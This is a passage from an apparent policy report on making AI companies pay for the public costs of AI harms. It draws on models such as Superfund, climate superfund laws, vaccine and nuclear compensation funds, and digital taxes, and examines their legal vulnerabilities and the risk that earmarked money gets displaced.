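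Superfund still had more money than before. For fiscal year 2024 it had $538 million from Congress's ordinary budget and $1.2 billion in tax revenue. In five of the years between 2008 and 2021, its whole budget had been below $1.2 billion. A new AI levy could easily miss its forecast by as much as Superfund's taxes did, because officials would have no past receipts to base the forecast on. A crisis line that hired counsellors expecting £17 million and received £4.7 million would have to dismiss most of them, so the treasury should guarantee the line's budget for the first few years.

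### Charging oil companies for past emissions

In 2024 Vermont and New York passed laws that adapt Superfund's liability rules to climate change. Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* describes these laws as a way for states to recover money from fossil fuel companies for adaptation projects, such as flood defences. Neither law requires the state to prove that a company did anything wrong. Both cover companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions, counted from 1995 to 2024 in Vermont and from 2000 to 2024 in New York.

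New York wants to collect $75 billion in total, or $3 billion a year for 25 years, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The state would divide this among the companies in proportion to emissions from the fuel they extracted or refined anywhere in the world. If the liable companies accounted for 300 billion tons of emissions and one of them for 15 billion, that company would owe 5% of the total, which is $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year. Vermont did not fix a total in advance, so its officials first have to work out what the emissions have cost the state.

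These schemes have yearly payments and an earmark, as harm levies do, but an oil company can't reduce its bill by changing what it does now, because the emissions have already happened. At most, the laws might persuade other industries that a state could one day bill them too.

Two federal judges have blocked New York's law. On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for a group of states led by West Virginia and for several business organisations. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) explains that Sannes found New York was in effect regulating emissions beyond its borders, which is a matter for the federal government under the Clean Air Act, and was also intruding on foreign affairs. She relied on a 2021 appeals decision that had rejected New York City's claim for damages from oil companies, and saw "very little daylight" between that claim and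 the new law. *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (Jones Day, 2026) says this was the first time a federal court had struck down a climate superfund law on Clean Air Act grounds.

On 23 September, Judge Castel of another federal court in New York ruled for the federal government on similar grounds. The state has appealed against both decisions, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026).

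Business groups and the federal government are separately challenging Vermont's law. Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard arguments in March 2026 and appears not to have ruled by early December. The 2021 decision also binds Vermont's federal court, but Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* suggests that the judge could limit it to lawsuits and not apply it to a statute.

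The Supreme Court may settle the matter for every state. On 5 October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a case about whether local governments can sue fossil fuel producers over climate damage. The justices seemed split, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). The decision may not come until spring 2027 and could end all such efforts by states, Winters (2026) reports in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*. Lawmakers in several other states told Winters they still wanted their own climate superfund laws.

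Calculating liability from worldwide emissions greatly weakened New York's case. ArentFox Schiff's *NY Climate Superfund Law Falls on Federal Preemption Grounds* quotes the court's view that liability for emissions around the world was "simply beyond the limits of state law". A state that charged AI companies for their sales to its own residents, to pay for its own crisis line, would be less exposed to that objection.

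### The proposal for an AI Superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024), published in October 2024, Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, proposed an AI version of Vermont's law. AI developers would pay part of what governments spend recovering from cyber-attacks, if investigators could trace a meaningful share of those attacks to advances in AI. Large companies that replaced workers with AI too quickly would help pay to support and retrain those workers.

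Frazier thinks dividing the bill among developers may be easier than people expect, because a handful of them dominate the market. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 large general-purpose models when he wrote, and some of these had more than 100 million monthly users. But he admits it is "a big assumption" that the attacks can be traced to AI, and that the scheme would work only if officials could calculate each company's share fairly and accurately.

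Officials can divide costs among companies more easily under climate laws than they could for AI harms. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company's oil it came from, so a company's share of the tons is also its share of the contribution to warming. Officials may disagree about how much warming has cost Vermont, but that affects the total bill more than how they divide it. AI harms have no common unit like the ton. The number of models or users a company has reflects its size, but is a poor measure of how many attacks the company made possible.

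In this invented example, three developers have to share a £100 million bill for cyber-attacks.

| Developer | Models | Monthly users | Attacks traced to it | Bill by models | Bill by users | Bill by traced attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 million | 10 | £40m | £10m | £10m |
| B | 5 | 800 million | 30 | £10m | £80m | £30m |
| C | 25 | 100 million | 60 | £50m | £10m | £60m |

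Developer B could owe between £10 million and £80 million, depending on the measure. Traced attacks are the fairest of the three measures, but skilled attackers hide their tools, and investigators may find it easiest to trace attacks to companies that keep good records. Those companies would then pay more than companies that keep none.

A government could add up what each harm costs public services in money, so that an hour of a hotline's time and a day of a fraud officer's count toward the same total. That would help to set how much to charge the industry, but it wouldn't show which company caused which harm.

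Frazier also has to explain why a developer should pay when a criminal misuses its model. He compares developers with car makers, who pay for defects but not for accidents that are entirely the driver's fault. In his view, a company that can't make a model resistant to causing serious social harm should not release it. This standard is demanding because the ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. It would be more reasonable to hold a developer liable for leaving out a safeguard that its competitors already use.

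The charge for job losses has a different problem, because a formula based on redundancies can miss the company whose use of AI led to them. Suppose a start-up with ten employees and a lot of AI takes the customers of a firm with 500 employees, and the older firm closes. The start-up would owe nothing because it dismissed nobody. The older firm would be charged, if anyone was, but it would have no money left to pay.

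The original Superfund is a better model for AI than Vermont's law because it doesn't require officials to assign every harm to a company. Suppose AI-related work costs a child-protection hotline £10 million a year. Solvent companies that broke a safety rule pay the £2 million that investigators trace to them. Another £3 million comes from apps whose owners have disappeared, and £5 million from images that could have come from any of several models. This remaining £8 million is the orphan share, and a levy on the industry would cover it. AI's orphan share would probably be much larger than Superfund's, because an image often carries no trace of the model that made it, whereas waste stays in the ground along with other evidence of who left it there.

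Lawmakers should be more cautious about copying joint and several liability. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that offered it is fairly clearly responsible, but the developer's responsibility is unsettled. Under joint and several liability, a court that found both responsible could make the developer pay everything just because it had more money. Victims would be more likely to be paid, but developers might be discouraged from releasing free models.

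### Compensation funds

Superfund pays to clean up contaminated land, and separate laws determine whether people who became ill from the waste get compensation. Other schemes collect money from an industry to pay injured people directly. The United States has one for vaccines and another for nuclear accidents. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed "AI guarantee schemes" funded partly or wholly by the AI industry.

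| Scheme | Who can claim | What they must prove | Can they still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine injury programme | People whom a covered vaccine has injured, or their families | An injury on an official list that began within a set time, or else that the vaccine caused the injury | Only after claiming from the programme, and not over the vaccine's design |
| US nuclear liability law | Anyone who suffers injury or financial loss in a nuclear accident | That the accident caused the loss; after a serious release, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault | Yes, and the money comes through such claims, but a cap limits the total |
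| AI guarantee schemes | People with little chance of winning a lawsuit over harm from AI | That AI caused a loss, though not that anybody could have foreseen it | Yes, since the schemes would work alongside ordinary liability |

Congress created the vaccine programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. It charges 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the charge on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. An injured person claims against the government in a special court, and doesn't have to show that the manufacturer made a mistake. An official list of injuries simplifies many claims. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can show another cause.

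A government could charge AI companies per conversation in the same way, but it would struggle to write the list. In the earlier example of chatbots and mental health, heavy users had 2,500 cases a year, of which 500 would not have happened without chatbots. If the government presumed under the list that chatbots had caused all 2,500, 80% of the claimants would receive money for an illness they would have had anyway. If each claimant instead had to prove that a chatbot more likely than not caused the illness, a typical claimant could show only a one in five chance. Without further evidence, all 2,500 would lose, including the 500 whom chatbots had harmed.

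A levy that pays for services avoids this problem because nobody has to know which patients are the extra 500. All 2,500 would get care. The levy would not compensate them for lost earnings or suffering, but patients with good evidence could still sue for that compensation.

Nuclear operators pay most of their share only if there is an accident. Each plant has $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million. With more than 90 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. It needs no standing fund, and it gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other operators' plants.

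In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting parts of this law to AI accidents that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only the model's developer would be liable, up to a fixed cap, whether or not it was at fault. It would also have to buy insurance, because a company can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, and because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay for some of that danger in advance. Trout argues that premiums would be too expensive without the cap, and that raising it far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful.

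Trout does not propose that every developer contribute after one developer's accident. That part of the nuclear law would be hard to copy because there are so few frontier developers. If six of them had to provide $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion. A disaster serious enough to trigger the payments might also frighten away customers and investors, leaving all six short of money at once. The method also needs a single accident to trigger payment, so it would be useless for funding a crisis line that gets a few more calls each night.

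Erdélyi and Erdélyi's guarantee schemes are for people whom the courts can't easily help. Courts usually limit liability to kinds of harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Some AI systems learn to act in ways that nobody could have predicted, so a victim might lose even when it's clear what happened. Others might have a good claim that would cost too much to pursue. The schemes would pay these people quickly, much as deposit insurance pays savers when a bank fails. Erdélyi and Erdélyi oppose extending strict liability to these cases because they think it would punish developers too harshly and discourage innovation.

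The argument from unforeseeable harm is weaker now than it was in 2020. A company that sells a voice-cloning tool in 2026 can foresee that criminals will use it for fraud, and a chatbot company knows that some of its users will be suicidal. A fund for unforeseeable harm would also give companies a reason to look less carefully for dangers. The argument about legal costs is still good, because someone who loses £2,000 to a cloned voice will not hire experts to find out which model made it.

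### When someone finds the culprit

Suppose a crisis service spends £4,000 helping a man whom a chatbot had encouraged to harm himself. He later sues the chatbot company and wins £50,000 for lost earnings and suffering. He shouldn't get the £4,000 as well, because he never paid for his care. If the service can't claim it either, the company avoids part of the cost of its wrongdoing, and the rest of the industry helps cover it through the levy.

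A public service may have no right to recover its costs from whoever caused the harm unless the levy law provides one. American courts have often refused to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services, such as firefighting, from the person who made them necessary, unless a statute allows it. Superfund gives both the EPA and private parties a right to recover clean-up costs, and they can sometimes claim before every question about a site is settled. In a 2021 case described by the MGKF Litigation Blog, an appeals court let plaintiffs pursue claims for money they had already spent, because they might never be repaid as a result of the EPA's investigation.

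America's oil spill fund is an even closer model for an AI levy. A tax on each barrel of oil has provided most of its money, and the fund pays for emergency work and some victims' losses straight away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The government can then recover the money from whoever spilled the oil. A victim who accepts a payment hands over the right to claim for that loss, so nobody collects twice. The fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, and it can keep paying for some time even though Congress let the tax expire at the end of 2025.

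Recovery has to cost less than it brings in. A crisis line would lose money if it spent £5,000 on lawyers to recover £40 for a call. Britain's National Health Service avoids this problem with fixed charges. When an injured person receives compensation, the company or insurer that pays it must usually also pay the health service a set amount for the treatment. An AI levy law could set similar charges. It could also let the fund bring a single claim when one product had harmed thousands of people, as American states did when they sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers.

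AI companies would probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return for paying the levy, and vaccine manufacturers got some. They could fairly argue that they need to know what they will owe and shouldn't pay twice for the same harm. But if a company paid £10 million in levy and then carelessly released a product that did £100 million of damage, full immunity would save it £90 million, net of the levy, and remove its best reason to be careful. Superfund's taxes give no such protection, so a chemical company that has paid them for years still owes the cost of cleaning up its own site.

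The fund can avoid charging twice for the same harm by using the money it recovers to reduce the levy. Suppose it wins £3 million from a company that pays 40% of the levy. If the government cuts the next year's levy by £3 million for everyone, that company gets £1.2 million of its own money back. The law should give the whole reduction to the other companies, which had been paying for harm they did not cause. It should also let the fund pursue its claim even if the victim settles privately. Otherwise a company could offer a victim a slightly larger payment to sign away the service's claim to £4,000.

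## Legal limits on charging AI firms

A tax raises money for public purposes. A fee pays for something the payer receives, such as a licence or an inspection, and a penalty punishes someone for breaking the law. A government needs different legal authority for each, and courts strike them down for different reasons.

| Charge | Authority needed | Common grounds for challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | The legislature's power to tax, or a power that it has passed on to a city or agency | It singles out one kind of business or reaches activity elsewhere |
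| Fee | A law that lets a public body recover its costs | It raises more than the service costs, or the payer gets nothing for it |
| Penalty | A law that defines the offence | Nobody proved the offence, or the amount is excessive |

A harm levy usually looks more like a tax than a fee, because a crisis line mainly benefits its callers, not the chatbot companies. Giving the levy another name may not stop a court from treating it as a tax. Congress used the word "penalty" for a payment required of people without health insurance, but in 2012 the US Supreme Court upheld it as a tax under the Constitution. The Court also held, however, that the payment was not a tax under a statute that restricts tax lawsuits.

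### Chicago's social media tax

Chicago's charge on social media companies comes closer to a harm levy than any other American charge on online firms. Since January 2026, these companies have owed the city 50 cents a month for each Chicago user whose data they collect, beyond the first 100,000. A company with 1.1 million such users owes $500,000 a month. City officials must put the proceeds into a special fund for mental and behavioural health.

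The tax probably doesn't cover most chatbots. It excludes search engines, email and cloud software, according to EY's *Chicago's new social media amusement tax is effective January 1, 2026* (2026). The definition of social media lists artificial intelligence among the formats in which users view and share images, videos and audio. An app for sharing AI-generated videos might therefore owe the tax, while a companion app that only exchanges private text messages probably would not.

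Mayor Brandon Johnson defends the tax by arguing that social media harms mental health, particularly among young people, so the companies that profit from it should help pay for care. The legal basis is Chicago's power to tax amusements. The city treats using social media as an amusement, like going to a concert. Because most platforms charge no admission, it bases the tax on the number of users whose data a company collects.

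Chicago has won a similar case before. A county judge upheld its amusement tax on streaming services (Reed Smith, *Circuit Court of Cook County upholds amusement tax*, 2018), and an appeals court agreed in 2019. But streaming customers pay that tax as a percentage of their subscription, whereas social media companies owe the new tax themselves.

Chicago first expected to raise $31 million in 2026 and now expects $48.6 million, according to WTTW News' *Johnson's Proposed Budget Spends $66.2M* (2026). That is equivalent to about 8 million taxable accounts a month, or roughly three per resident. The city has held back all of the money in case it loses in court. Mayor Johnson's proposed 2027 budget would spend $66.2 million and keep $31.2 million in reserve. "We may have to return money we have already spent," said council member Nicole Lee. If the city had to refund two full years of receipts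 at the end of 2027, it would owe about $98 million and have less than a third of that set aside.

### NetChoice's four arguments

NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued Chicago in March 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four arguments, most of which could also be used against a state or city levy on chatbots.

The biggest threat to such a levy is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law from 1998. It bars states and cities from imposing "discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce", meaning taxes they don't generally impose on similar transactions made by other means. In 2013, the Illinois Supreme Court used the Act to strike down a tax rule for retailers that advertised online, because the rule did not cover those that advertised in other ways. Electronic commerce includes free services, so a chatbot company would keep the Act's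 protection even if it charged nothing.

Chicago could reply that social media has no offline equivalent, so the tax cannot be discriminatory. NetChoice cites a 1998 congressional committee report stating that services sold only over the internet would be protected from taxation altogether. A committee report carries less weight than the statute itself, which refers to "similar" services. But if a court accepts NetChoice's reading, no state or city could tax chatbots alone.

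The Act does allow fees for "a specific privilege, service, or benefit conferred". Chicago would struggle to use this exception because its ordinance gives the tax's purpose as "revenue generation". New York's assessment on frontier developers is more plausibly a fee, since it pays for the office that supervises them. A levy for a crisis line would be harder to defend as a fee.

NetChoice's second argument concerns Chicago's power to tax. Under the Illinois constitution, the city may not tax an occupation without the state legislature's permission. The legislature has let it tax amusements, but NetChoice argues that people also use social media to look for work and follow the news, and that a website isn't a "place" of amusement. In 1988 the state's supreme court stopped Chicago from extending its amusement tax to health clubs and racquetball clubs. A city that wanted to charge chatbot companies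 would have the same difficulty, because people use chatbots for many things besides amusement. A state legislature could avoid this problem by imposing the levy itself.

The third argument is that the tax violates free speech. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. Each publication's first $100,000 of supplies was exempt, so one newspaper company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court objected both to a special tax on the press and to the small number of publishers who paid it. NetChoice says that Chicago's 100,000-user threshold also singles out a few publishers, and that its exemption for "bona fide" news sites makes the tax depend on what a site publishes.

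Chicago has a more helpful precedent from 1991, when the Supreme Court let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers and magazines. But Arkansas was applying a general sales tax, while Chicago designed its tax for one type of company, so the Minnesota case seems closer to Chicago's.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's output is speech. In a 2024 case, the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to display as expression, but the case did not involve chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's companion chatbots was speech. Even if courts decide that chatbot output is speech, governments can still apply ordinary taxes to AI companies, just as they tax newspapers' profits.

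A levy with different rates for different products would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Under the New Zealand formula applied earlier, companion apps owed 5.6% of their revenue and general assistants 0.7%. A companion-app company could argue that the government was taxing emotional conversation more heavily than help with homework. The government could more easily defend a higher rate based on records of harm, or on features such as messages that urge users to return, than one based on what people talk about.

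NetChoice's last argument concerns trade between states. A state tax has to be "fairly apportioned", so that companies operating in several states don't pay more than those operating in one. NetChoice gives the example of a student from New York at a Chicago university, who could count as a resident of both places. If every city and state copied Chicago's tax, a company would pay for that student twice. This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because a law could count each user in only one place or deduct tax already paid elsewhere. Chicago's ordinance has no such deduction.

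Reed Smith (2026) thinks the tax may also be too vague and may break an Illinois rule that similar taxpayers must be treated alike. On 31 July the city asked the court to dismiss the case (*Defendants’ Memorandum in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by early December, and the next hearing was set for 8 December. The case will go to trial if the city's motion fails, and NetChoice will almost certainly appeal if it succeeds.

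### Maryland's advertising tax and the Illinois plan

In 2021 Maryland became the first state to tax digital advertising, and lawmakers intended the money to help pay for school reform (Bramwell, 2026, *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*). On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down the tax and ordered refunds for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock.

The Maryland Tax Court decided that online and offline advertisements are similar because both are meant to make an impression that leads to a sale. Maryland taxed only online advertisements, so it violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The result might have been different if the state had taxed all advertising, according to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026).

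A court that compared chatbots with offline services by their purpose might treat a companion app as similar to a telephone chat line or a paid counsellor. A state that taxed only the app would then be discriminating. It could avoid this by taxing counsellors too, but it would make no sense to tax counsellors to fund counselling.

The court also objected to Maryland's rates, which rose from 2.5% to 10% with a company's worldwide revenue. A company with worldwide revenue of $500 million owed $250,000 on $10 million of online advertising sold in Maryland, while a company with $20 billion owed $1 million on the same amount. An AI levy with a single rate on revenue from the state's own residents would avoid this problem.

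Maryland appealed the ruling in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar laws in the past year, as TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) notes. Washington's law may be safer because it also covers most offline advertising.

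Illinois will also have a statewide version of Chicago's social media tax from 1 January 2027. A company with at least 1 million users in the state will owe $165,000 a month, plus 50 cents for each user above a million. One with 3 million users would pay almost $14 million a year. The state expects to raise $200 million annually, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026).

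The legislature passed this charge, so NetChoice can't argue that a city exceeded its powers. Its September lawsuit instead relies on the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Talamonti (2026) calls the charge a "fee" in *Maryland ruling may impact new Illinois taxes*, but a fee may still be a tax under the Act if neither users nor companies get anything in return. Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation told Talamonti that some of the arguments against the charge were even stronger than those against Maryland's tax, because the charge was so broad and badly drafted.

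A separate Maryland dispute concerned what companies may tell their customers. The state let companies raise prices to cover its advertising tax but banned them from listing the tax as a separate item on bills. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the ban in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman* (2025), finding that Maryland could not silence companies to protect itself from criticism. If an American AI levy added 50 cents to a chatbot bill, the company would therefore have to be allowed to list the charge and blame the government for it.

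That court did not decide whether the tax itself was legal. It had already ruled that another federal law, the Tax Injunction Act, barred most of the other claims (PwC, 2025). The Act generally stops federal courts from blocking state taxes, so companies have to pay first and then challenge the tax in state court. Maryland's tax survived for more than five years before a court ruled on its merits. If a state charges a true fee instead of a tax, it may avoid the Internet Tax Freedom Act, but it may also lose the protection of the Tax Injunction Act, and a federal judge could then block the fee before it raised any money.

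### What Congress could do

The Internet Tax Freedom Act binds only states and local governments, so it would not prevent Congress from imposing a levy on chatbots. The free-speech limits would still apply. Congress would also have to decide how much discretion to give the agency that set the rate. The Supreme Court clarified the limits on such discretion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025.

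The case was about the universal service charge, which American telephone companies pay out of their revenue from interstate and international calls. The money goes into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural clinics. Congress did not set a rate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates it every quarter by dividing the expected cost of the subsidies by the industry's expected revenue. In mid-2025 the rate was about 36%.

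Consumers' Research, a conservative non-profit group, argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its power to tax to an agency. It lost 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance by stating whom the programme should help and requiring "sufficient" funding for it. That word set both a lower and an upper limit, because the FCC could not collect more than the programme needed. The majority saw no need for a maximum rate in the statute. It also accepted that a private company prepares the cost estimates, since the FCC makes the final decision. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress had let an agency decide how much tax to collect.

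This favors a federal levy based on cost recovery. Congress could name the services, such as the 988 crisis line and the CyberTipline, and let an agency recalculate the rate each year to cover their AI-related costs. A law that told the agency to charge whatever was needed to "reduce the harms of AI" would be riskier, because almost any sum could fit that description. A levy based on what the industry could afford would also be riskier.

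Congress could also stop states from charging AI companies. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, including taxes and fees aimed specifically at AI systems. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft legislation to override many of them. The order can't override a state tax without an act of Congress or a court ruling. A state that hired crisis counsellors with levy money would risk losing that money in either way.

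### The judgment on the EU's supervisory fee

In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's first fees under the Digital Services Act because of how the European Commission had adopted its method of counting users. That method largely determines each company's share of the bill. The court did not object to charging platforms for their own supervision.

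The Commission had set out the method for calculating the fees in its individual decisions to the companies. The court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a general set of rules that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, so the companies got no immediate refund and the Commission had time to replace the decisions using the correct procedure. The Commission could keep much the same method if it put it in a delegated act.

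An EU law on an AI levy should include the formula for calculating it, or at least state which body may write the formula and how. If the law leaves officials to decide how to count users or cases, companies will have an easy procedural argument against the levy, even when the total is fair.

Paying for crisis lines would raise a further problem for the EU. It adopted the Digital Services Act under its treaty power over the single market. Using that power requires only a qualified majority of governments, but it does not cover tax measures. The Act's supervisory fees fit within it because they pay for enforcing the Act. A charge for mental health care looks much more like a tax, and EU taxes generally need every government to agree. A proposed EU tax on digital services failed in 2019 because governments did not all agree. Individual countries could more easily impose their own levies, especially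 since they already run most of the services.

### What Britain would need

The Gambling Act 2005 let British ministers impose a levy on companies that hold gambling licences, but no government used the power until 2025. Because the law was already in place, ministers needed only regulations to introduce the levy, which both Houses of Parliament approved. Licensing makes the levy easy to enforce, because the regulator knows who the operators are and an operator that doesn't pay can lose its licence.

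No equivalent licence exists for AI companies, and under the Bill of Rights of 1689 British ministers need Parliament's permission to impose a levy. The courts apply this rule strictly, even when the charge is small and the company agreed to it. After the First World War, the official in charge of food supplies let a dairy company buy milk on condition that it paid two pence a gallon. The company agreed but later refused to pay, and the courts ruled in its favour because Parliament had authorised controls on the milk trade but not the charge.

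Ofcom's existing power to charge online companies would not be enough either, because those fees cover its own regulatory costs. Ministers would need a new act of Parliament that did the work a licence does for gambling:

- It would have to define which AI products are covered, including chatbots that fall outside the Online Safety Act.
- Companies would need a duty to register and to report their British revenue or users.
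- A public body would need powers to inspect records and collect the money, including from companies with no British office.
- The act would need penalties for not paying, since there would be no licence to take away. It could also let the collector recover the debt from a company's British affiliates.
- It should earmark the money for named services.

Britain's digital services tax shows that a government can charge firms without licensing them. Since 2020, large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces have owed 2% of the revenue they earn from British users. They register with the tax authority and calculate what they owe. Parliament could ask the same authority to collect an AI levy and pass the proceeds to a commissioner, the body that chooses which services to fund.

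The AI Bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants could include the necessary powers. But if it provided only that ministers "may" charge a levy, they could choose not to, as they did for 20 years with gambling. Parliament could instead require a levy to begin by a fixed date.

### Trade threats

Most of the largest AI companies are American, so the US government may treat another country's levy as an attack on American business. A levy may also break the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, under which countries that have promised to open a sector to foreign suppliers must treat them no worse than domestic ones. A levy that doesn't mention nationality can still break this rule if its thresholds happen to cover foreign companies and exclude local rivals.

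Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign measure and respond with tariffs without waiting for a trade tribunal. In January 2021 the office concluded that Britain's digital services tax discriminated against American companies. That June it announced 25% tariffs on some British goods but suspended them immediately. It dropped the tariffs after the two governments reached a deal later that year, and Britain has kept its tax.

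Canada gave in to American pressure over its 3% digital services tax. Large technology companies were due to make their first payments on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and on 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would scrap the tax. In August, Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes with new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. The export limits would especially hurt a country that wanted to build its own AI industry.

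Retaliation could cost far more than the levy raises. In the earlier example, a levy on a £2 billion consumer AI market raised £19 million for mental health care. If the United States responded with an extra 1% tariff on £60 billion of exports, the tariff would come to £600 million, more than 30 times as much. A finance minister might reasonably decide it was cheaper to fund the service from general taxation.

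A government that went ahead could reduce the danger by publishing the costs that the levy covers and charging domestic companies at the same rate. Trade officials would find it harder to call the levy discriminatory if a British chatbot company was also paying it. Exempting the first part of every company's revenue would be safer than setting a high threshold that only American companies pass. A low rate would also help. The levy in the example is 0.95% of domestic revenue, less than half the rate of Britain's digital services tax, which survived a formal American investigation. None of these measures would stop an American president who objected to any charge on AI companies.

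## Keeping the money for its purpose: tobacco and other earmarked funds

A mental health service gets £100 million a year from ordinary taxation. A new levy on AI companies raises another £30 million, which by law may go only to that service. The treasury then cuts its own contribution by £20 million.

| | Before the levy | With the levy and no cut | With the levy and the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary funding | £100m | £100m | £80m |
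| Levy money | £0 | £30m | £30m |
| Service's total budget | £100m | £130m | £110m |
| Freed for other public spending | £0 | £0 | £20m |

The service gains only £10 million, even though the treasury has obeyed the earmark and passed on every pound of the levy. This is budget displacement, in which a government withdraws ordinary public funding from a service once earmarked money arrives. The government can do this because an earmark controls only the new money.

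ArcaMax's *Swap funds or add services?* reports that Scott County, Indiana, spent more than $250,000 of its opioid settlement money from drug companies on salaries for its health director and ambulance staff. The county had already budgeted for those salaries, so it used the freed money to buy an ambulance and build up a reserve for the health department.

Displacement can also happen without a cut. If the service's costs rise by £10 million, the treasury can hold its contribution at £100 million and let the levy pay for an increase that the treasury would normally have covered. Nobody can prove this is displacement, because nobody knows what the treasury would have done without the levy.

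Some displacement is fair. If £20 million of the service's existing work was already due to AI, taxpayers had been paying costs the industry should have covered, and the cut gives them their money back. But a government that makes this cut shouldn't also promise patients £30 million of extra care.

### How much earmarked money reaches its purpose

Some of the best evidence comes from American state lotteries. Of the 38 states with lotteries at the time, 16 reserved the profits for primary and secondary schools. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) tracked spending in the lottery states over time and found that each earmarked dollar raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. At that rate, a £30 million levy would give the mental health service £15 million to £21 million more. To give the service the full £30 million more, a government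 would need to raise £43 million to £60 million.

Other studies are less encouraging. A Mercatus Center study of American states found that earmarked taxes tended to increase total government spending but had little effect on the programmes they were meant to fund. *Does Earmarking Lead to More per Capita Public Health Spending?* (Khanal, Mintz and MacKinnon, 2024) compared countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and found that earmarked taxes did not lead to higher public health spending per person. Countries with earmarked taxes may have spent over $800 less per person, but that figure is hard to interpret because they may differ from other countries in many other ways. The lottery study is a better guide to what happens when new money arrives in an existing budget.

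Earmarks can also change who benefits. Bell, Wehde and Stucky found in *Supplement or Supplant?* that lottery money earmarked for higher education slightly increased total state funding and greatly increased merit-based scholarships, while need-based aid fell. An AI levy could similarly pay for a well-publicised new chatbot helpline while the ordinary crisis line lost staff.

### The 1998 tobacco settlement

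In the mid-1990s, American states began suing tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. In 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest companies. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies would pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, according to GAO, and then keep paying indefinitely. Each state gets a fixed percentage of the annual total, which rises with inflation and falls when cigarette sales fall.

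The agreement did not require the states to spend any of the money on health. In *Tobacco Settlement*, Shames (2007) told a Senate committee how the states had allocated almost $56 billion between 2000 and 2005, including money borrowed against future payments.

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $16.8bn | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | $12.8bn | 22.9% |
| Unallocated | $6.6bn | 11.9% |
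| General purposes | $4.0bn | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | $3.4bn | 6.0% |
| Education | $3.1bn | 5.5% |
| Debt payments on tobacco bonds | $3.0bn | 5.4% |
| Help for tobacco growers and their regions | $2.0bn | 3.6% |
| Tobacco control | $1.9bn | 3.5% |
| Social services, reserves and tax cuts | $2.4bn | 4.3% |

States gave slightly more to tobacco growers and tobacco-growing regions than to tobacco control. They could defend much of their spending as a refund to taxpayers, who had already paid for smokers' treatment, because the lawsuits had been about past medical bills. But the agreement left prevention programmes to compete for money with everything else a state might want to fund.

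States diverted the most tobacco money when budgets were tight. In 2004 they used $5.1 billion, or 44% of that year's money, to cover budget shortfalls. The next year they used only $261 million. By then, legislatures in 30 states had passed laws restricting how the money could be spent, and voters had approved restrictions in six. Limits approved by voters are likely to last longer, because a legislature can usually repeal its own restriction when money is short.

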